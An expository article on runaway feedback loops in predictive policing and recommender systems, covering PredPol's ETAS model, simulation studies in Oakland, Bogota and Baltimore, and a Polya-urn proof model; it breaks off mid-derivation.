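# Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing and Recommender Systems

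## How a system comes to change the data it is judged by

In a predictive system, a feedback loop is a cycle in which the system's outputs change the data used to retrain or evaluate it. Retraining means fitting the model again on data gathered since deployment. Researchers have looked for such loops in many fields, and predictive policing and recommender systems are two of the most discussed.

In policing, a feedback loop can start with one patrol. Software ranks city blocks by predicted crime, and a commander sends officers to the top-ranked block, where they arrest a man for carrying drugs. The arrest goes into the crime database, which the next forecast draws on, and the block's predicted rate goes up. A block two miles away may have had just as much drug dealing that evening, but no officers were there, so none of it entered the database.

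A film site's recommendations can change the click data used to train its model. Suppose the site predicts that a viewer likes thrillers and puts one at the top of the home page. The viewer clicks on it, perhaps out of interest or perhaps because it was the first thing on the screen. Either way, the click enters the training set as evidence that the viewer likes thrillers, and the retrained model recommends more of them. The viewer might have preferred a documentary, but the site didn't show one, so the click data has no record of that preference.

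Both records are accurate, since the man had the drugs and the viewer did click. But each system helped determine which facts entered its record, and the records don't show how much of the pattern comes from that selection.

### Forecasting where crime will happen

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) defines predictive policing as using past crime incidents in a set of regions to decide where to send patrol officers to detect crime. This definition covers place-based systems, while others score people.

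PredPol is the best-known place-based product. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes how its algorithm ran each day in trials in Los Angeles and Kent. The software divided the map into cells of 150 by 150 metres, roughly a city block. Every hour the police records system sent new crime reports to a server, with the type, date, time and address of each. At four in the morning the program re-estimated its model from the previous 365 days of records and gave every cell a score. At roll call, officers received a printed map with the twenty highest-scoring cells marked as boxes and were told to spend their spare time in them. The next morning's input included any crime entered in the database that day.

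The scores come from the ETAS model (short for "epidemic-type aftershock sequence"), which borrows its form from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in its cell, as a tremor raises the chance of aftershocks. For cell $n$ at time $t$ the predicted rate is

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

The first term, $\mu_n$, is the background rate, the level of crime that the cell has all year round. The sum runs over every earlier crime in the cell, at times $t_n^i$. The size of the aftershock, $\theta$, is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. It has to stay below 1, or the chain of aftershocks would never die out. The decay rate, $\omega$, is how fast the extra risk fades.

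Suppose a cell has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or one every fifty days, and let $\theta$ be 0.3 and $\omega$ be 0.1 per day. A burglary there immediately raises the rate by $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$, to 0.05, or one crime every twenty days. About half of this increase is gone after a week. The increase can easily be enough to lift the cell into the top twenty. Only those twenty cells get patrols, so the cell in twenty-first place gets none, however close its score is to the one above it.

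A crime record also has a slower effect, through $\mu_n$, which the program estimates from the same 365 days of records. The program gives each past crime a probability of being background and a probability of being an aftershock of some earlier crime, recomputes the parameters from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. So one record raises the cell's score sharply for some days and slightly for a year.

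The formula has no term for where the police were. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of aftershock crimes may end because police intervene, which is "unaccounted for by the model". The formula also counts a record the same whether a resident telephoned or an officer happened to be there. As Ensign and colleagues put it, PredPol in effect predicts where incidents will be recorded rather than where crime will happen.

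### Discovered and reported incidents

Police record some crimes because an officer was present to observe them (discovered incidents) and others because a victim or resident contacted the police (reported incidents). Drug possession mostly enters the records by discovery, since neither buyer nor seller is likely to call the police. Burglary mostly enters by report, since a householder can find the broken window and call the police regardless of where officers were patrolling.

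Only incidents that officers discover themselves depend directly on where the software sent them, so the strength of the loop depends on which records a department feeds in. The arrest in the opening example is the bad case, but not every product relied on arrests. According to the National Academies, one early place-based tool used incident calls, calls for service and the type, time and place of crimes, but not arrest data. The Los Angeles trials of ETAS also forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police presumably learn about mostly from victims.

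Reported incidents are also an imperfect measure of crime. Mohler and colleagues note that victims underreport all the offences in their trials. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the chance of a crime becoming known to the police varies with race, sex and age. This error need not grow with each round of patrols, unless the patrols change how willing residents are to call.

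### Predicting a click

A recommender system ranks items by each user's predicted response, such as a star rating, a click or minutes watched. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives a simplified example with a single item, such as one video. The input for each user is the share of relevant past recommendations that the user clicked on. A logistic regression turns this share into a predicted probability of interest. If the prediction is above 0.5, the platform shows the video among its top recommendations. It then observes whether the user clicks, adds the input and response to the dataset, and retrains the model.

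Suppose a platform shows a video only to users whose predicted interest is above a threshold, and collects responses only to what it shows. A user just below the threshold, at 0.45, never sees the video, so the platform never gets a response that could show the prediction was too low. If a user just above it, at 0.55, dislikes the video, their response corrects the prediction the same day. Underestimates that keep a video hidden can therefore last much longer than overestimates that cause it to be shown.

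Developers usually score recommenders on logged behaviour, fitting the model on one part of the log and checking its predictions against the rest. They may score predicted ratings by the average size of the error. A common measure for ranked lists is normalised discounted cumulative gain, which gives more credit when relevant items are nearer the top. But the log comes from an earlier recommender. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, point out that only recommended items get feedback, and that this feedback can go into the test set as well as the training set. A new model can then score well for agreeing with the old one's choices.

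### Runaway and damping loops

A feedback loop can be runaway or damping. In a runaway loop, each round pushes the system's estimates further from the truth. Ensign and colleagues use "runaway" to describe police repeatedly returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate, and they prove in a simple model that this can happen. In a damping loop, acting on a prediction makes the predicted event rarer in the data, so the estimate falls back. For example, a patrol car in a box flagged for burglary may deter a burglar, so no burglary is recorded and the box drops down the list after some weeks.

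Medical predictions can also change the outcomes they are judged by. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients will die. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a poor forecast, who then dies as predicted. The paper contrasts this with a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. A high score leads to follow-up care, which keeps the patient out of hospital.

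When police act on a forecast, its accuracy score can become too low or too high. Mohler and colleagues expected accuracy to fall once officers acted on the forecasts, because patrols would suppress some crime in the boxes. If a forecast let police prevent every burglary in its boxes, its accuracy score would be zero. In a runaway loop, officers patrol the predicted boxes and find offences because they are looking there, and each offence counts as a successful prediction, which makes the system seem more accurate than it is. Both effects can occur in the same box, with more drug arrests and fewer burglaries.

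A runaway feedback loop can eventually stop growing. Pagan and colleagues note that engineers distinguish reinforcing loops, which amplify a disturbance, from balancing loops, which shrink it, and that a reinforcing loop can still settle if something in it reaches a limit. A police force, for example, has a limited number of officers. Once all of them patrol one neighbourhood, the allocation cannot become more lopsided, and the system may look stable even though the allocation is wrong.

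### Five places where a loop can close

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by which part of the process the decision changes. They checked this classification against 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system at all | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and their speech drops out of its data |
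| Individual | The person or place itself | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The measurements that serve as the model's input | A borrower repays a loan and the credit score rises |
| Model | Which cases enter the data for training or testing | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high predicted risk brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |

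The arrest in the opening example belongs to a model loop, because the patrol determines which crimes enter the data. Deterrence differs because it changes the true rate of incidents, not just the record of them. Pagan and colleagues discuss a case in which inspectors divide their time among several sites, and incidents rise at sites nobody inspects and fall elsewhere in proportion to inspection. They class this as an individual loop and also call it adversarial, their term for loops in which people respond strategically to the decisions.

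One of their conditions for ruling out a model loop is that new cases enter the dataset regardless of what the system decides. A crime forecaster that excluded arrests and used only reported incidents would come close to meeting this condition. It could still have an individual loop, because patrols can deter a burglar whose victim would have reported the burglary.

A film site can easily have three feedback loops. Viewers respond only to what the site shows them (the model loop), their click histories reflect what it offered (the feature loop), and their tastes may change as they watch (the individual loop). The last two are hard to tell apart in a log, because a change in taste can produce the same clicks as a change in what the site offers. Loops are not always harmful. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, the recommender initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a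 scale from 0 to 1, and the feature loop removed the error as better information came in.

### What a test on old data assumes

Before a police force or platform adopts a model, someone normally tests it on past data by fitting it to earlier records and counting how many later ones it predicts correctly. A test that nobody repeats after deployment is a one-time validation. It relies on the assumption that data will arise in the same way after deployment as before, which Fybish and Susnjak describe as the standard assumption of supervised machine learning. Deployment can break this assumption because people act on the predictions.

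The notation makes the gap easy to see. Write $m$ for the model, $z$ for a single case and $\ell(z; m)$ for the size of the model's error on that case. A test on historical data estimates the average error over a fixed distribution of cases $D$:

$$R(m) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\ell(z; m)]$$

Once the model is in use, its users face a different quantity, the "performative risk":

$$PR(m) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(m)}\,[\ell(z; m)]$$

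Here $D(m)$ is the distribution of cases that results from using $m$. The two are practically equal for a weather forecast, since forecasts do not affect rain. They may differ greatly for a patrol map or a home page, and the historical test cannot measure the difference.

Arrest records from before a system is deployed already reflect where officers patrolled. A model that reproduces those patrol patterns will do well on held-out arrests from the same years, because the test data have the same gaps as the training data.

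Data also drift for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an ageing population, and this too can leave an old test out of date. Drift that the model causes is harder to catch early. Fybish and Susnjak cite Khritankov, who argued that the effects of a loop may become visible only after the model has been in use for some time. A check in the first week could therefore miss them.

A silent test, in which predictions are made and scored but nobody acts on them, measures forecasting skill better than old records do. Mohler and colleagues ran silent tests to keep the effect of directed patrols out of their accuracy figures. Because a silent test excludes that effect, it cannot show how those patrols would change the data.

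Research on recommenders has relied heavily on the assumption that the data distribution stays fixed. Stoecker and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline, without updating the model. They also screened 347 papers for methods of countering bias that researchers had tested over repeated retraining or on live users, and found 24 that qualified.

### Where police use such systems in 2026

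In the United States, standalone predictive policing products have mostly disappeared. The Los Angeles Police Department dropped PredPol in 2020, and the company later renamed itself Geolitica. *What Works in American Policing*, a series from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that SoundThinking has since absorbed Geolitica's clients and includes prediction in a wider suite of products. Federal agencies have moved towards flagging individuals. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) collects press reports of Border Patrol stops that followed an algorithm's analysis of driving patterns, and of Homeland Security teams that pick people out by their financial activity. Immigration officers also choose where to raid using ELITE, a tool that maps the likely addresses of deportation targets.

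Britain is expanding place-based forecasting. In August 2025, the UK government announced that it wanted an AI-supported map predicting where knife crime is likely in England and Wales to be in use by 2030. In January 2026, £115 million followed for a national centre, Police.AI, which is to make approved tools available to all 43 forces, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026). Several forces already use predictive analytics, according to *Police.AI*, a commentary from RUSI, a London security think tank. Outsiders have little information with which to judge these systems. Jorgensen and colleagues found that police forces had published only two records under the national algorithmic transparency standard as of 2025.

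The Home Office is also giving 27 forces a map of knife-crime hotspots, precise to 0.1 square kilometres. Police Professional's *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots* (2026) reports that the mapped areas will get more patrols, new cameras, live facial recognition and knife arches (walk-through metal detectors). Arches detect knives that no resident would have reported. If those finds go into the next version of the map, the areas with arches will look worse because more knives were detected there. Hospital and ambulance records of stab wounds would be a partial check, since they do not depend on where the police put the arches.

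## Simulated patrols in Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore

To test whether a crime forecast is accurate, researchers need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on where the police went, and few cities have one. Real forecasts are also hard to get. The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology companies, reported that there were few independent reviews of predictive policing software because the companies had not released their raw data. Several research groups have used simulations instead. They run a published forecasting algorithm on real or synthetic crime data for a city, and they set what a patrol adds to the next day's records.

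Much depends on how a simulation models the effect of patrols on crime data. In a simulation of Oakland, a patrol increases recorded crime in its cell by a fifth. In a Baltimore simulation, a single officer detects half of the crimes in a neighbourhood. In a Bogotá simulation, patrols have no effect on the data.

### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested how PredPol's algorithm would have handled drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because people report their own drug use in health surveys, which gives an estimate of the offence that doesn't depend on police patrols. Such an estimate is much harder to find for burglary or assault.

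The police data in the comparison came from Oakland's crime reports for 2010 and 2011. About 65% of the drug incidents in these reports concerned possession, according to *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), the non-profit where Lum and Isaac did the work. Drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

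To estimate drug use, Lum and Isaac combined a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents whose make-up matches the census, with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health. *Predictive Policing*, a primer on the mathematics by Johnson, McKenzie and Wong, explains that a statistical model used each person's demographic characteristics to estimate the probability that they had taken drugs in the past month. Adding up the probabilities in a grid square gives the expected number of users there, so 400 residents with an average probability of 0.1 would count as 40 users.

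Unlike the police map, the resulting map shows estimated drug use spread across the whole city, varying mainly with how many people live in each square.

Some of that evenness comes from the method. The model uses residents' demographics but not their neighbourhood, so it would miss a district where drug use was unusually high. Lum and Isaac accept that national data cannot describe Oakland perfectly. They argue that the survey is still a better guide than police data, because it is designed to reach a representative sample and because people have more reason to hide drug use from the police than from health officials.

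They then ran the ETAS model on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square for extra patrols. It mostly flagged squares that the police records already over-represented. Black residents would have come under targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all these groups. Low-income households would also have come under targeted policing at disproportionately high rates.

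The study's best-known numbers do not involve a feedback loop, because the algorithm used a fixed set of records that its forecasts did not change. The numbers show that a forecast can inherit a skew from past patrols, but not that the skew grows.

In a second experiment, Lum and Isaac sent simulated patrols to the flagged squares on each day of 2011 and increased the number of crimes observed there by 20%. They added the extra crimes to the data used for later forecasts, then compared the predicted crime rate in targeted squares with the rate elsewhere, using a run without the extra crimes as the baseline. With the extra crimes, the ratio of the two rates climbed away from the baseline, so the forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the places the algorithm had already picked.

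The article's description suggests that this loop can grow only so far, because the simulation adds 20% to the real records and not to the already inflated ones. Suppose the real records show ten drug crimes a month in a square that stays on the list all year. The simulation raises the count to twelve every month, but doesn't add another 20% to reach 14.4 the month after. Once all the past data the algorithm uses includes the extra 20%, this source of growth ends. The experiment shows that the forecasts move in the wrong direction, but it gives little indication of how far a real loop would go. The 20% is also an assumption, since nobody had measured how many more drug crimes Oakland's officers would find on a directed patrol.

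Ensign and colleagues later used the same Oakland records in a mathematical model where the loop has no such ceiling.

### Objections to the Oakland study

The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson called the study hypothetical in The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* (2018). He shared the worry about racial bias and agreed that forecasts built on drug arrests would discriminate. But he wrote that Oakland did not use PredPol, and that the company avoided predicting drug crime or using arrests because it knew the forecasts would discriminate. Other critics questioned the estimate of where people take drugs.

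HRDAG replied that the critics were wrong to think it had used arrest data. The article had used the word "arrests" loosely for a general audience, but the dataset was a version of the police department's crime reports. It included drug incidents that led to no arrest or citation, which made it very similar to the data PredPol uses. HRDAG also argued that switching from arrests to reports would not remove the bias, because that would require the police to learn about crimes equally in all neighbourhoods and then make arrests only in the poor and non-white ones.

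This reply is right about the dataset, but it doesn't address the part of the objection that matters most for feedback. Drug records are mostly discovered incidents, whether or not an officer made an arrest, while most other crime records are reported incidents. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024) cites research in which around 80% of reported crimes were reported by victims and witnesses and about 6% by police on the scene. Extra patrols can therefore inflate the record far less for burglary or car theft than for drugs. PredPol said that it left out drug offences and traffic citations as well as arrests. If so, the loop in the Oakland simulation would be much weaker in the product, though differences in who calls the police could still bias the forecasts.

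Lum and Isaac answered the point about drug crime in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*. They said they had chosen drug crime because they needed an offence with an independent measure, and that their argument applied to any police data. They also showed that drug forecasting was less far-fetched than Ferguson implied. The National Institute of Justice, a US federal research agency, had offered over $1.2 million in prizes for crime forecasts, and one category was street crime, which included drugs. Teams led by a PredPol co-founder and by the lead data scientist of HunchLab, a rival product, both won money. Hamden, Connecticut, had asked vendors to bid for a contract to predict gang activity and drug crime. Police in Kent had used PredPol to forecast nuisance crimes, which also depend heavily on an officer's discretion, and its forecasts kept covering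 the same places.

Oakland had budgeted $158,400 over two years to buy PredPol. The police department cancelled the contract after an internal committee found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime. The committee also worried about the effect on minority neighbourhoods.

Ferguson was right that no department had run the system that Lum and Isaac simulated. The Kent example comes closest to a real case, but repeated forecasts for the same streets don't prove a feedback loop, because nuisance crime may really be concentrated there.

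The remaining objection is that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live doesn't show where drug crimes happen. HRDAG cited research finding that most drug use happens indoors, in private homes or in social settings such as parties and nightclubs. It added that possession, which made up most of the records, is more likely than dealing to happen near a person's home. Drug use in nightclubs doesn't support this argument, because it happens away from home, and police may also find drugs on people where they buy them. Still, public drug use would have to be extraordinarily concentrated to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests by itself.

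HRDAG's better answer was that the 20% experiment doesn't depend on the health survey. Even if the records started out representative, patrols would make them unrepresentative by adding recorded crimes in targeted squares. This is correct as long as patrols do add to the record.

### Victim reports in Bogotá

PredPol's defence assumed that victim reports were a safer input than arrests. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested this by giving a similar model only victim reports. They needed a city with survey data on how many people in each district are victims of crime and how many of them tell the police. Such surveys are rare. The US survey publishes results only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas, but Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across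 the city's 19 urban districts twice a year.

In the first half of 2014, between 5% and 18% of residents had been victims of a crime, depending on the district. Between 13% and 33% of the victims had reported it.

The simulation starts with too many crimes and removes some in two steps. Akpinar and colleagues first generated six years of candidate crimes with a self-exciting model, the family to which ETAS belongs. In each district $d$ they then deleted candidates at random until the number left matched the survey. These are the true crimes. A second random deletion left only the reported ones. The expected numbers are

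$$N_d^{\text{true}} = \frac{\text{population}_d \times \text{victimisation rate}_d \times 12}{40}, \qquad N_d^{\text{reported}} = N_d^{\text{true}} \times \text{reporting rate}_d$$

The 12 is the number of the survey's half-year periods in six years. The 40 shrinks the population so the program runs faster.

The district of Usaquén has 501,999 residents, a victimisation rate of 18% and a reporting rate of 13%, with about 27,100 true crimes and 3,500 reported ones. The district of Kennedy has 1,088,443 residents, a victimisation rate of 13% and a reporting rate of 28%, with about 42,400 true crimes and 11,900 reported ones. Kennedy has 1.6 times as many crimes as Usaquén, but 3.4 times as many reports because a larger share of its crimes is reported.

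Akpinar and colleagues trained one model on all crimes and another on only the reported ones, using 1,500 days of data. Each model then picked the 50 cells with the highest predicted crime on each of 189 further days. The cells were one kilometre square, and 50 of them cover 5.7% of the city. They ran the simulation 50 times.

The model with complete data gave every district about the right number of hot spots. The model with only victim reports moved hot spots from districts where few victims call the police to districts where many do. Usaquén got 20.4% of the hot spots its true crime warranted, and Kennedy got 126.1%, or about 3.3 cells too many on an average day.

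With complete data, a cell needed about 0.5 expected true crimes a day before the model would flag it, in every district that regularly had hot spots. With victim reports, this threshold fell to 0.27 in Kennedy and rose to 0.73 in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where only 15% of victims report. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe thus needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be flagged.

Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district much closer to the truth, but the predicted hot spots were often in the wrong cells within the district. Suppose that two cells each have ten crimes and that victims report a fifth of them on average. By chance, one cell may produce three reports and the other only one. Dividing by 0.2 gives the correct total of 20, but the cell estimates are 15 and 5 when both should be 10. Correcting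 this would require a reporting rate for each cell, which would mean separate surveys in hundreds of tiny areas. Most surveys also record where victims live, not where the crime happened.

The model's errors in Bogotá don't follow income. Usaquén, which had the largest shortfall of predicted hot spots, is one of the city's wealthiest districts. Akpinar and colleagues suspect that its low reporting rate partly reflects its high share of burglaries and thefts, which victims may see as less serious. Among the districts with too many predicted hot spots, one is middle class and others are working class. In a city where reporting follows income or race more closely, the same error could mainly affect one group.

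This study does not simulate patrol feedback, because the reports its models receive each day do not depend on where police are sent. It shows a bias that is present from the start and stays about the same size. That bias is evidence against the claim that victim reports make a forecast fair, but the study does not test whether they make it stable.

Patrols may also change how often people report crime, though the evidence points both ways. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018), a dissertation by one of the Oakland researchers, cites a study of 26 large American cities in which 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. If more patrols lead to more calls, reported incidents can also feed a runaway loop. The dissertation also cites research from Milwaukee, where minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police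 officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Heavy-handed patrols could then produce a damping loop, in which the forecast falls because residents have stopped calling, even though the crimes continue.

### Three forecasting methods in Baltimore

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) put patrols back into the simulation and asked whether older ways of choosing where to patrol also create feedback loops, which the earlier studies had not examined. Long before PredPol, police departments usually made that choice from maps of recent crime. If those maps also create feedback loops, showing that PredPol does so is not much of a reason to prefer the maps.

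The study used real crime records from Baltimore, where the police began to adopt predictive tools around 2018. It compared PredPol's ETAS model with kernel density estimation, a standard way of drawing hot-spot maps that places a small smooth bump at the site of each past crime and adds up the bumps. Unlike ETAS, kernel density estimation does not use the time of each crime. Semsar and colleagues tested a short-term version with one month of crime history, which is closer to normal police practice, and a long-term version with a year, the same amount PredPol received.

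The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. On the first day, each method placed its officers using all the crimes recorded beforehand. After that, it learned about a new crime only if an officer detected it or a resident reported it. For a crime in a neighbourhood with $k$ officers, the chance of detection was

$$P(\text{detected}) = 1 - (1 - p)^k, \qquad p = 0.5$$

Each officer has an independent chance $p$ of noticing a crime, so it goes undetected only if every officer misses it. If $p = 0.5$, one officer detects 50% of the crimes in the neighbourhood, two detect 75% and four detect about 94%. With no officers, the chance of detection is zero.

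The researchers simulated eight settings, one for each combination of police force size (40 or 400 officers), crime data (all crimes or only aggravated assaults) and share of crimes that residents reported (none or 40%). They calculated the 40% figure from national reporting rates. They ran each setting 20 times and averaged the results.

How strong the loop can be depends heavily on how much crime residents report. When they report nothing, a neighbourhood without officers adds nothing to the data, however much crime it has. When they report 40% of crimes, such a neighbourhood still adds to the data. If the program counts each crime only once, the chance that a crime enters the data is 40% with no officers in the neighbourhood, 70% with one and 96% with four. Even so, the first officer raises the number of recorded crimes by 75%, compared with the 20% increase that Lum and Isaac assumed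 for a patrol in Oakland.

Semsar and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of all crimes that officers detected. They measured racial fairness by comparing majority-Black with majority-White neighbourhoods on their average share of the police and on police relative to crime. They also used the Gini coefficient to measure inequality across all the neighbourhoods.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings. It was the racially fairest in five settings when measured by share of police, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. It also treated individual neighbourhoods most evenly in six. The short-term map, which is closest to ordinary practice, treated them least evenly in all eight. These results count against the assumption that dropping the software would make patrols fairer.

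But PredPol's lead shrank as the simulation went on. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. PredPol's fairness also worsened in more settings than that of the other two methods on most measures:

| Settings out of eight in which fairness worsened | PredPol | Short-term map | Long-term map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
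| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In most settings, PredPol's bias also grew fastest, both between neighbourhoods and in police relative to crime. The exception was the racial gap in average police share, which changed fastest under the short-term map in five settings. The long-term map was generally the slowest to change, probably because a few weeks of skewed detections make little difference to a year of history. Semsar and colleagues think this ranking could reverse in a longer simulation. They stopped at 300 days because crime patterns in the real records also shift over time, and over a longer period those shifts would have been hard to separate from the effects of the feedback loop.

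A city that tested these methods on the first day would have had good reason to choose PredPol, but less reason by day 300.

### White neighbourhoods in the Baltimore results

The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the simulation included. With only aggravated assaults, PredPol's placement of officers became increasingly biased towards Black neighbourhoods. With all crimes included, it drifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and some of these, including Mount Vernon and Canton, ended up with a larger share of the police than of the crime. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. The drift shows that a feedback loop amplifies whatever pattern the records contain, rather than always shifting police towards the same racial group.

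Some of the improvements were misleading. In every setting where the racial gap narrowed, the trend was towards the group that had started with fewer police. Suppose that Black neighbourhoods begin with a larger share of officers and the loop gradually moves officers to White neighbourhoods. The gap shrinks to zero and then grows again as White neighbourhoods become the more heavily policed. An auditor who measured the gap at the halfway point would find almost none, even though the loop was still moving officers.

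The Oakland and Baltimore studies measured different things, so the result for Baltimore's White neighbourhoods need not contradict the Oakland finding. Lum and Isaac compared the forecasts with a health survey. Semsar and colleagues had no outside measure and treated the police records as a complete list of crimes. If past patrols had left Black neighbourhoods overrepresented in those records, heavy policing there would look like a fair response to crime in the simulation. The researchers name this as a limitation. The Baltimore result therefore shows that some White neighbourhoods got more police than their recorded crime would justify, but not whether the records were fair.

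Another limitation is that every neighbourhood has the same 40% reporting rate, although Bogotá showed how much damage unequal rates can do.

The most important limitation of the simulation is that patrols do not deter crime. The crimes come from a fixed historical list and happen on schedule however many officers are present, so a patrol can only add to the record. Real patrols may also prevent crimes, and police departments send officers to hot spots because they expect them to. Trials have had mixed results. According to Akpinar and colleagues, one in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime, while one in Pittsburgh reported that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots. If patrols deter even some of the crimes they would otherwise have detected, the loop in Baltimore would grow more slowly, and with enough deterrence it would become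 a damping loop.

The detection rate also looks too high. One officer is unlikely to notice half of all the crimes in a neighbourhood, since many happen indoors. In the Pittsburgh trial, officers made four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols. Officers detect more crimes than they make arrests for, but probably nowhere near half. The figure of about 6% for crimes reported by police on the scene also suggests a lower rate. A lower rate would make resident reports a larger share of the data and so weaken the loop. The Baltimore results are therefore more useful for comparing the three methods than for predicting how fast patrols in a real city would become skewed.

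### Whether the bias comes from the data or the model

Lum and Isaac blamed the data. They wrote that the algorithm did what its designers intended and reproduced the patterns in the records it received. HRDAG added that any reasonable machine-learning model would have made very similar predictions. The Bogotá study supports this view. When Akpinar and colleagues repeated their test with a simple moving average of past crime in each cell, which does not model aftershocks, hot spots shifted between districts in much the same way.

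Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argued that the choice of model can create bias by itself. The aftershocks in the ETAS model are based on a theory of crime called the near-repeat thesis, which seems to fit burglary fairly well. They wanted to know how the model would handle crime that doesn't follow this pattern.

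The simulation scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so every cell had the same underlying crime rate. Police recorded about 30% of crimes as a baseline. Each day, the chance of recording a crime went up in cells where the ETAS model predicted a high rate. The increase ranged from zero in cells far below the average predicted rate to a maximum in cells far above it.

The feedback loop was visible by day 10. By day 48, the cells had separated into a group with many recorded crimes and a group with few, although true crime was still random everywhere. By chance, a few cells had more crimes than usual in the first days, so the model predicted more crime there and police recorded more there. The predictions continued to match the records even after the initial excess had ended.

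This result shows that a feedback loop can start without biased records, so a department that completely cleaned its historical data could still end up with false hot spots.

The experiment doesn't show that the ETAS model is to blame, though. Chapman and colleagues ran another small test in which police activity had no effect on the records, and the model correctly treated the random crime as background and found no hot spots. Semsar and colleagues point out that this test changed the model's input data but not the model, so it can hardly prove that the model was the cause. They add that hot spots might have formed because there were only enough patrols for ten places. This second criticism doesn't seem to fit the experiment, since Chapman and colleagues describe an increase in recording across all the cells, with the size of the increase depending on each cell's predicted rate.

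The Baltimore study comes close to a fair test of the model, which would change the forecasting method while keeping the patrols and the recording rule the same. All three methods received crimes from the same city under the same detection formula, and all three became more biased in at least some settings, but at different speeds. Changing the crime data while keeping PredPol reversed the racial drift. Semsar and colleagues conclude that both the data and the model matter.

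The disagreement is partly about two different errors. In Bogotá, the error came from unequal reporting, and switching models barely changed it because patrols didn't affect the data. Patrols did affect the data in Baltimore, so the model helped determine how quickly new errors built up. A department could fix one kind of error and still have the other.

Wu and Frias-Martinez built a forecasting model that estimates under-reporting from local conditions such as poverty and unemployment, and adjusts its predictions to account for it. In tests on Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis, the forecasts became fairer but less accurate. Some loss of accuracy is expected if forecasts are scored only against recorded crimes, because correct predictions of unreported crimes aren't counted as correct.

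How much patrols add to the record may matter more than the starting data or the model. When Chapman and colleagues raised the baseline recording rate and lowered the maximum that police could add, the cells no longer split into two groups. The loop was also weaker with the low crime counts in real police data from Kent, but the forecasts matched true crime poorly, and the researchers called that result inconclusive.

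## A two-neighbourhood model that proves when the loop runs away

The simulations in Oakland, Baltimore and Kent each had many components, so it is hard to tell which one made the patrols drift. Ensign and colleagues simplified the problem until they could prove what happens. Their model city has two neighbourhoods, A and B, and one police officer. Each morning the department sends the officer to one of them, choosing at random in proportion to the crimes on record. If A has 60% of the records, the officer has a 60% chance of going to A. Any crime the officer finds there is added to the records and changes the odds for the next morning.

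The target is a proportional allocation, in which a neighbourhood with 60% of the crime gets 60% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues asked whether the daily updates would bring the patrols to that allocation.

### Recorded crimes as balls in an urn

Mathematicians have studied this kind of process for a century, using an urn of coloured balls. *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010) describes the original version, which Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923 as a simple model of a contagious disease. The urn starts with one white and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. After one white draw, the chance of drawing white next is 2/3, and after two it is 3/4.

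In the policing version each ball is a recorded crime and its colour is the neighbourhood. Drawing a ball decides where the officer goes, and the balls added afterwards are the day's new records. A replacement matrix lists how many balls go in on average:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}$$

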